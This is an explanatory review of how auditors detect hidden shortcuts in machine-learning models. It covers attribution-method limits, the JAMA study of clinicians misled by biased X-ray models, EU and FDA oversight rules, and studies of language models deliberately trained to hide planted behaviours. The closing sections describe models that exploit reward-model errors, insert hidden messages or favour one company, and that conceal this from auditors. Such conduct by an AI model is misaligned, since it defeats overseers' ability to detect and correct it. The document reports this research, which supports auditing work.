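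Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the horse case. They used the same LRP settings as Lapuschkin's team and showed that LRP would probably have highlighted a watermark even if the classifier had ignored it. But the horse result holds up, because cutting and pasting the watermark changed the classifier's answers. The neural network's maps of the horses also highlighted the animal rather than the watermark, so the maps do not always pick out the most salient feature. Clark's team tested one network design with default settings, and other designs might produce more faithful maps.

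### Mathematical limits on attribution

Some of these failures follow from the properties that made the methods attractive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages how much the output changes as features are revealed in different orders.

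A model with one feature shows where the trouble comes from. Let the feature be the darkness of a tag, with a baseline of 0, and suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing the darkness of a film's tag from 5 to anything between 4 and 6 would affect the output. Completeness forces the tag's score to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0. Consider three invented networks whose outputs change in straight lines between these points:

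| Network | Output at 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | Attribution for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

Between 4 and 6, network A does not respond to the tag and network B responds strongly to it, but they have the same attribution. Network C responds exactly as B does, but its attribution is zero. The score depends on the network's behavior at the baseline, far from the film the auditor is interested in.

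Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can be arranged for any two kinds of local behaviour, provided that the networks under consideration can represent functions made of straight pieces, as most can. Suppose an auditor uses the attribution to decide whether a network responds to a feature. Let sensitivity be the chance of flagging a network that does, and specificity the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the worst case. Then

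specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee better.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so trained networks might still happen to avoid the bad cases. Bilodeau's team checked this with networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time to see how each network behaved, then tried to predict the result from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but these experiments treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weaker evidence about an object as large as a tag.

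The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient uses no distant baseline. It correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, but not necessarily that of removing a tag, which is a larger change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network many times to find out. Suppose the output can change at a rate of at most *L*, the auditor varies a pixel within a distance δ, and only a change in output of at least ε matters. With *n* random trials, an auditor never accuses a network that ignores the pixel, and catches one that responds to it with a probability of at least

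1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and Bilodeau's team estimated that a watermark of ten pixels would need roughly 20,000. A computer can run that many trials for one suspected watermark but not for every possible group of pixels in an X-ray, so this method, too, works best when the auditor already suspects a particular feature.

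*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two equally accurate networks read the same X-rays, but one relies more on the lung shadow and the other more on the tag. A faithful ranking puts first whichever feature the network relies on more, so it differs between the two networks. A stable ranking is the same for both. A complete ranking always puts one feature above the other, so it cannot be both faithful and stable. An auditor of a single network can give up stability with little loss, since the two networks really do differ. The result is a bigger problem for someone who hopes to learn from one network's ranking which features matter for the disease.

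### Automated detectors

These tests mostly measured what a single explanation could show, or what a person could find by looking at explanations. Researchers have since built systems that combine evidence from many images, as SpRAy did. Some still need the auditor to specify a suspected shortcut, while others detect possible shortcuts automatically.

OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), belongs to the first group. To test whether a network uses a patient's sex as a shortcut for disease, the auditor trains two more networks. One predicts sex, and the other predicts the disease from data in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks them by importance for each network. It then measures how closely the audited network's ranking matches the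 sex network's, after controlling for the disease network's ranking. The researchers tested it on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, and on sex in chest X-rays and brain scans. The measure varied with how strongly the shortcut and the answer were correlated in the training data.

This approach can work for features that people cannot see, because nobody has to recognise them in the maps. It may also reduce the salience problem, since a bright object should be marked as important in all three networks and much of its effect should cancel out. But the auditor must suspect that the network uses sex and have a record of it for each patient. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, extended the method to find several patterns within one dataset, though it still needs a known attribute. On five collections, including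 skin lesions and tissue slides, some groups of images contained a large share of a network's errors.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, had already shown how to find suspected shortcuts at scale, with some human help. They used a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because its internal units are easier to interpret, and picked the five units that mattered most for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. People then looked at the pictures that activated each unit and judged whether it responded to the object or to something else. A unit that responded to flowers, for example, counted as spurious for monarch butterflies but not for daisies. People judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes.

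All 89 models that Wang's team tested were less accurate on pictures that lacked the spurious features, such as pictures of otters out of the water, and they tended to have trouble with the same classes. This suggests that users of many networks can learn of likely shortcuts from a search of one dataset. The result is consistent with the earlier experiments on random seeds, since networks can share their worst shortcuts and still differ in others. But the method can only find features that its one interpretable network has learned and that people recognise as irrelevant.

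In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) further reduced the human work for transformers, the design behind most current language models. They report better accuracy on the examples that shortcuts had caused models to misclassify. This is good evidence that the method finds something worth fixing, but it does not measure what share of shortcuts the method finds.

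Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, measured that share for sound. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound, and for each kind made a training set in which it always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Their detector had no information about which sounds were paired. It silenced short pieces of each recording to find the parts that most affected the classifier's output, and six audio-language models described those parts. Another language model looked for descriptions that recurred within a class, and the detector kept those on which at least three of the six models agreed.

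The researchers counted a shortcut as learned if average recall across the target sound and the other sounds fell significantly when the paired sound was absent.

| Target and paired sound | Recall with paired sound | Recall without it | Shortcut learned | Relevant description found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | yes | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | yes | "Male speech" |
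| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | yes | only "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | no | none, correctly |

The detector therefore named three of the four shortcuts, and it reported no paired sound for the dog classifier or for five others trained without the paired sounds. It did much better than an unaided auditor did with the tag, and the result shows that a system can find a shortcut without a hint. But with so few networks, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99% and a false-alarm rate of up to about 40%.

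That count of false alarms also leaves out some odd descriptions. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the detector reported "Beep", "Crowd noise" and "Explosion" as well as applause. Crowd noise was present in 21 of the 30 recordings the detector examined, so it could be a real shortcut that nobody planted. The detector probably mislabeled a burst of clapping as an explosion. An auditor would have to test each description by adding or removing the sound.

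Laughter and speech are easy to describe. Wind, which the detector described only vaguely, is more like the blurred background that the attribution maps failed on, because it has no clear edges and can last through a whole recording. A missing class would be even harder for this kind of detector to find, because the detector describes what a network responds to, and a missing class is something the network never learned.

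## Clinicians shown explanations from a biased model

If an audit misses a shortcut, the clinicians who use the model may be the last people who could catch it before it harms a patient. In a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch such shortcuts. They gave their models known biases, much as Adebayo's team had planted hospital tags, but showed the explanations to hospital clinicians who were diagnosing a patient.

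### What the clinicians saw

The study included 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each took an online survey of nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, with their symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had each contributed.

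Clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without a model, to set a baseline. In the next six, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. The scores came from a standard model for three of these patients and from a biased model for the other three. The researchers did not tell participants which model had produced the scores. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

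Each participant saw scores from a model with one of three biases, according to a copy of the trial's registry record on Syfrah. One model always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient had a body-mass index of 30 or more. The second did the same for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the third for COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. In each case, the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. For any score above 50, the explanation was a Grad-CAM heatmap laid over the X-ray.

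The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows what the age bias looked like. The team had trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a clue to age. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted part of the lung. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the biased heatmaps were obvious and had expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

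### What happened to their accuracy

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The 95% interval for the baseline was 68.3% to 77.8%. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, the mistake the biased models encouraged.

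With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have done nothing, or they may have recovered as much as 7.2 of the 11.3 points lost. Jabbour and her colleagues concluded that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly stronger than this interval supports. But the study does show that clinicians did worse with the biased model and its heatmaps than with no model.

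Some later writers use the study to argue that explanations are harmful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites the 9.1-point loss in arguing that explanations can make it harder for users to notice errors, and recommends verifying models instead. But the loss was no smaller without heatmaps, so the study is not evidence that the heatmaps increased it, though verification may well be the better approach.

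### Why the heatmaps did not restore accuracy

Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap is meant to communicate and what a particular one shows. To use the heatmap of the bones correctly, a doctor has to know that the colours mark what affected the score, rather than where the disease is. The doctor then has to notice that bones are no evidence of pneumonia and conclude that the score is worthless. But the doctor could also reasonably conclude that the heatmap is just crude, since maps from sound networks often highlight irrelevant objects too, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

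A heatmap also shows where a feature is without naming it. When it highlights the bones, nothing in the picture indicates that the feature is age, so a doctor who rejected that score would still not know to reject the score for the next 85-year-old. And a high pneumonia score doesn't look odd in any one elderly patient, because pneumonia is common at that age. The bias would be easier to see in a list of scores for many patients, but each participant saw only three from the biased model.

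According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so they had no reason to look for such a bias. A warning might have helped, as it did with one kind of explanation in the dog-breed study.

### What a survey of vignettes can show about practice

The comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps is strong because the researchers assigned clinicians to the two groups at random. The comparison with the baseline is a little weaker because every clinician saw the vignettes without a model first and could have become more practised or more tired by the later ones.

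The losses could be larger or smaller in a hospital. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful and can order another test. But doctors are often in a hurry, and Rohan Khera and colleagues, in a JAMA editorial, expected time pressure to make such errors worse. The participants, whose median age was 34, were clinicians who treat patients on the wards. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better.

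The biased models were wrong in an extreme way and supplied half of the predictions. If a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for a fraction *q*, it would lower average accuracy only if

11.3 × *q* > 2.9 × (1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above about 20%. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives 33%. A hospital where one patient in ten was over 80 could therefore see its average accuracy rise after it installed the model with the age bias, while its oldest patients received worse diagnoses than before.

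### Later experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Experiments on medical images have found it repeatedly, though its size depends on what the experiments compare. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave an answer before and after seeing a heatmap and a model's prediction. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the model was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students.

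Other experiments compare clinicians' accuracy with right and wrong advice and find larger gaps, partly because right advice improves accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

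*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among doctors training in breast imaging. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases when a language model's risk estimate was right and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Only those early in their training did noticeably worse with wrong estimates.

A developer could try to protect clinicians by hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and real cases of respiratory failure. The clinicians first treated three patients without a model. For the next six patients, some clinicians saw every prediction, while the others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. The table covers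 only the conditions that the model tended to get wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Conditions left untreated | Treatments given for absent conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. When no prediction was shown, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have the disease, although each had to tick a box confirming that a missing prediction did not mean this. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

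A hospital would probably see a smaller benefit. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the known diagnoses, and about 89% of those they hid were wrong. A hospital would have to rely on something like the model's own confidence, and a network that follows a shortcut can assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

Experience seemed to help. When they saw the wrong predictions, doctors lost 10 points of accuracy, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, lost 18. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before lost 9 points and recovered all of them when the wrong predictions were hidden. Clinicians who hadn't used such tools lost 12 points and recovered 3. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often doctors. Like the results for breast-imaging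 trainees, these differences are a reason to try teaching clinicians about a model's weaknesses, but they don't show that a course would work.

Explanations have done somewhat better when users could check them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people used an AI system to help judge whether claims were true. The system's explanations identified the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported its verdict. Participants who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong verdicts more than those who saw none. Earlier fact-checking studies had found that fluent summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. The new explanations avoided that harm, which is a weaker result than helping people reject wrong verdicts. A reader can compare a quoted sentence with the claim, but a doctor has no similar way to check whether a highlighted patch of bone justifies a score of 90.

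Some evidence also suggests that doctors do not simply copy AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which the researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. However, similar notes don't show that the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

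### Trust that rises without better grounds

Researchers can measure how much people trust a model by asking them or by watching whether they follow its advice. A clinician whose trust is warranted should follow correct advice more often than incorrect advice, and a useful explanation should widen that gap.

Explanations can appear to improve people's judgement without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong. The share of cases in which people respond appropriately, by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, then rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 percentage points.

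Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when participants received one combined recommendation and by 3.8 when they received separate advice for each kind of data. But participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

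Confidence can also rise while accuracy stays the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation made them significantly more confident. The researchers had told them the system was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, participants would have done much better by always following it. They trusted it too little, and the explanation did not correct this.

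Clinicians' opinions of heatmaps are therefore weak evidence that heatmaps work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM, the method used in the JAMA study, high ratings for trust and ease of understanding. It also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

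A short run of good results can also produce unwarranted trust. Dratsch and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust it. Ten correct suggestions were weak evidence of reliability, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong.

### Transparency and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies partly on people noticing when a system goes wrong. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups. They must describe any features of the system that help explain its output, but only "where applicable".

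Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output and override it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

These duties have been postponed by amendments that came into force in July 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products, which include medical devices according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. Stand-alone systems on the market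 by 2 December 2027 are generally exempt until someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The amendments also affect how well hospitals could detect a biased model. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, although two thirds of Jabbour's participants lacked basic knowledge of AI. But the amendments also let more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as race, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help hospitals compare a model's errors between groups of patients, though Orrick notes that the change does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

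Articles 13 and 14 may not apply in full to medical devices. The European Commission can limit particular requirements of the Act where the law for a product already gives equal protection.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices

In the United States, Congress excluded some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the boundary in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be excluded, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. According to a summary by CITI Program, the FDA recommends describing the data behind the algorithm, the results of clinical validation, the known limitations and the patient-specific factors used in the logic. Software for urgent decisions generally cannot qualify for the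 exclusion, because clinicians would not have time for the review.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that software that analyses medical images cannot qualify either. Jabbour's models analysed chest X-rays, so a company selling one of these models would have to treat it as a device.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices and how they should manage the devices over their lifetime. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to describe the model's architecture, validate its performance across representative populations, address bias and monitor the device after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months.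 Even final guidance is not legally binding. According to Knobbe Martens, the FDA finalised separate guidance in August 2025 on plans for changing AI devices, which describe the intended modifications and how the company will assess them.

Generative AI devices are at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

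### Whether a company must identify the learned features

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires a company to identify which features its network has learned to use. The Act comes closest, by requiring technical documents that cover the system's general logic and the relevance of its parameters. A company could probably meet this requirement by describing the network's design, training data and purpose, without knowing that the network responds to bone density. The FDA's recommendation to list patient-specific factors would come close to requiring this identification for a model with named inputs, such as the pneumonia network of the 1990s. But an X-ray network's input is the whole image, and the recommendation covers only software that is not a device.

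Both regulators rely mainly on testing, disclosure and monitoring, which is closer to the view that good evidence of performance can justify trust in a model whose decision rule is unknown. This approach could have caught two of the three biases in the JAMA study. A company that compared its model's errors by age and weight would find too many false diagnoses of pneumonia in patients over 80 and of heart failure in patients with obesity, without looking at a heatmap. The COPD model's bias would be harder to find, because its errors depended on an X-ray filter that the company might not have recorded or suspected.

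The European approach also relies on human oversight to catch what testing misses. Jabbour and her colleagues wrote that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against a flawed model, and the later experiments mostly support this. A hospital that wants its staff to catch a fault like the age bias would probably do better to tell them that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 than to show them which parts of the image influenced its diagnosis, but it can only do so after someone has discovered the fault.

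## Language models trained to keep a behaviour hidden

An X-ray network gives one of a few possible answers, and somebody can eventually compare each answer with the patient's disease. A language model writes text, and most requests have many acceptable replies. If somebody asks for a dinner recipe and the model puts chocolate in it, nobody will record an error. An auditor would have to read many recipes to notice that chocolate turned up too often. The auditor therefore has to guess both what the model might do and when, without a complete list of either.

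People can also ask a language model about its own behaviour, which they cannot do with an X-ray network. But training shapes the model's reply just as it shapes the model's other output. To test how well audits work when asking doesn't help, researchers have planted behaviours in language models and trained the models not to admit them.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game. One group, mainly at the AI company Anthropic, trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to have a known fault. Four teams who did not know the fault then tried to find it.

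The fault concerned how companies train chatbots. People rate samples of a chatbot's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot could learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes, including giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. They trained Haiku on generated documents that presented the mistakes as the findings of an Oxford study, then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes.

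The model also began to exploit the other five, although no training example showed it doing so. When the researchers gave it a news article about a new mistake, it sometimes exploited that too, even while answering a question about a different article. Articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect. The researchers concluded that the model had the objective of doing whatever it had read that reward models score highly. An auditor who listed the 47 trained habits without finding this objective would not have predicted what the model did after reading about the new mistake.

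| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Conversations, then sparse autoencoder | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | The model's continuations of set openings, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | over 70 |

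To succeed, a team had to trace an example behaviour to the model's knowledge of the invented mistakes and identify more than 90% of them. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours.

### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the whole list *h* as a sum of a few learned patterns:

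*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ₖ*d*ₖ.

*b* is a constant, each *d*ₖ is a pattern, and *a*ₖ measures how strongly the pattern is present. Training keeps the sum close to *h* and nearly all of the *a*ₖ at zero. To interpret a pattern, a researcher reads the training texts on which its *a*ₖ is largest. Researchers usually call these patterns "features", but they are properties of the model's internal state rather than of the input.

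The researcher who solved the game for team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which patterns were active. After checking almost 200 patterns, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents.

Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler method would have worked. They used the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. An invented document came 20th, although only one document in 10,000 was invented. Because the search didn't use the audited model, Team 1's success is poor evidence that the autoencoder had extracted hidden information from the model. The autoencoder may only have matched one text about AI behaviour with others.

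The autoencoder did better than semantic search from other starting points. It also led to the invented documents from a recipe containing chocolate, or from just the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Semantic search usually failed from these starting points. Marks and colleagues concluded that such tools can help in principle, but that they would need to run more blind games to know whether the tools help in practice.

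Team 3 wrote the first words of a reply, such as the start of private notes about what not to mention, and let the model continue. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for these phrases when it found one of the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to recur.

Team 4 had no training data to check, so it could not rule out that the developers had trained each odd habit directly. It still came close to the answer. When asked to rate its own sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 1 to 10, the model gave an average of 8.5. The model would also have described the invented study in detail if asked about it by name. The team did not know to ask, much like an auditor who could easily test for a hospital tag but has never thought of tags.

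The four teams differed in size and all audited the same model, so their results cannot show which tools are best. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training documents stated the objective outright. If a model picked up an objective gradually from ordinary data, auditors might have no such document to find.

### An automatic auditor and 56 models

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an agent, a language model that plans and runs its own tests. They gave it 56 models to audit, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

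Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, and each behaviour appeared in four models. Two of the four learned it from 40,000 documents describing it, and the other two from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could talk to the model in all 13 configurations. In 12 of them it also had another tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

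| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, having the model write the user's messages, or having it continue plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The first of these, with prompts written in batches | 51.6% |
| The second, in batches | 53.2% |
| The third, in batches | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

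Testing prompts in batches made the agent more successful. A second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results to the agent.

In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a rate of about 37% for the agent alone and over 50% for the best tools. They later found a fault in the data used for the stronger training, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The figures above come from the repeated experiments.

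A developer would learn less from one run than even the 58% figure suggests, because the agent had been told that every model had a hidden behaviour, and the developer would still have to work out which of its ten guesses was right.

### A model that changes only for one company

The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in almost every reply, such as flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment. It often missed behaviours that appear only in particular settings. For example, one model favoured Russia's interests only in discussions of policy, and another inserted hidden messages into its output only when it appeared to be generating training data for other models.

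A third model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Suppose an auditor sends it 1,000 ordinary requests for feedback on a draft, and one such request in 10,000 mentions Anthropic. The chance that the sample includes at least one mention of Anthropic is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. Even then, the auditor could mistake the model's warm praise for ordinary politeness.

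The behaviour shows clearly only when the auditor compares the model's responses to the same flawed draft, sent once from somebody at Anthropic and once from somebody at another laboratory. Suppose a normal model points out the flaws 90% of the time. If the audited model praises the Anthropic version without criticism in three separate tests, the chance that a normal model would have done the same is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Once the auditor thinks to vary the company, a few messages are enough to detect the behaviour.

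The agent rarely thought of the behaviour unaided. Having the model write the user's side of many conversations helped, but none of the tools that read the model's internals did. The model's training material was full of Anthropic researchers, so it wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. Using this method, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when the model had learned it from documents and 14 of 16 when the model had learned it from conversations. In both cases, the model had received the weaker training not to admit the behaviour.

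### Why reading the internals helped mainly on easier models

Five of the tools used the model's internal activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary words. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know from the text the other model was processing.

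One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the version that learned this from documents and had the weaker training, the agent alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active patterns for AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the batch tools, which need no access to the model's internals.

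The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% across all models of this type. They left the rate at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations and lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Averaged over all configurations, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

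A model that has processed 40,000 descriptions of a behaviour probably represents the behaviour in terms close to those descriptions, and an oracle or an autoencoder reports in words. A model that has learned only from examples may act on the pattern without representing a summary of it. Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence for this. Before they trained the models not to admit their behaviour, those that had learned from documents stated it in reply to about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations did so for about 9%. It is less clear why the stronger training also made the internal tools less useful. Two of the five tools alter the activations so that the model's replies reveal more, and training a model not to admit its behaviour could weaken these. The other three only read the activations and do not depend on what the model admits.

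### Good evidence and wrong conclusions

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They showed the tool's output to a judge, another language model that knew the planted behaviour, and asked whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often did little to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Writing prompts in batches removed this problem, which is probably much of why batching worked.

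Other tools distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. Petri is an automatic tester whose standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit sabotage. Agents that read summaries of its conversations asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, the agent found the model's habit of agreeing with users even when they were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, was worse because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

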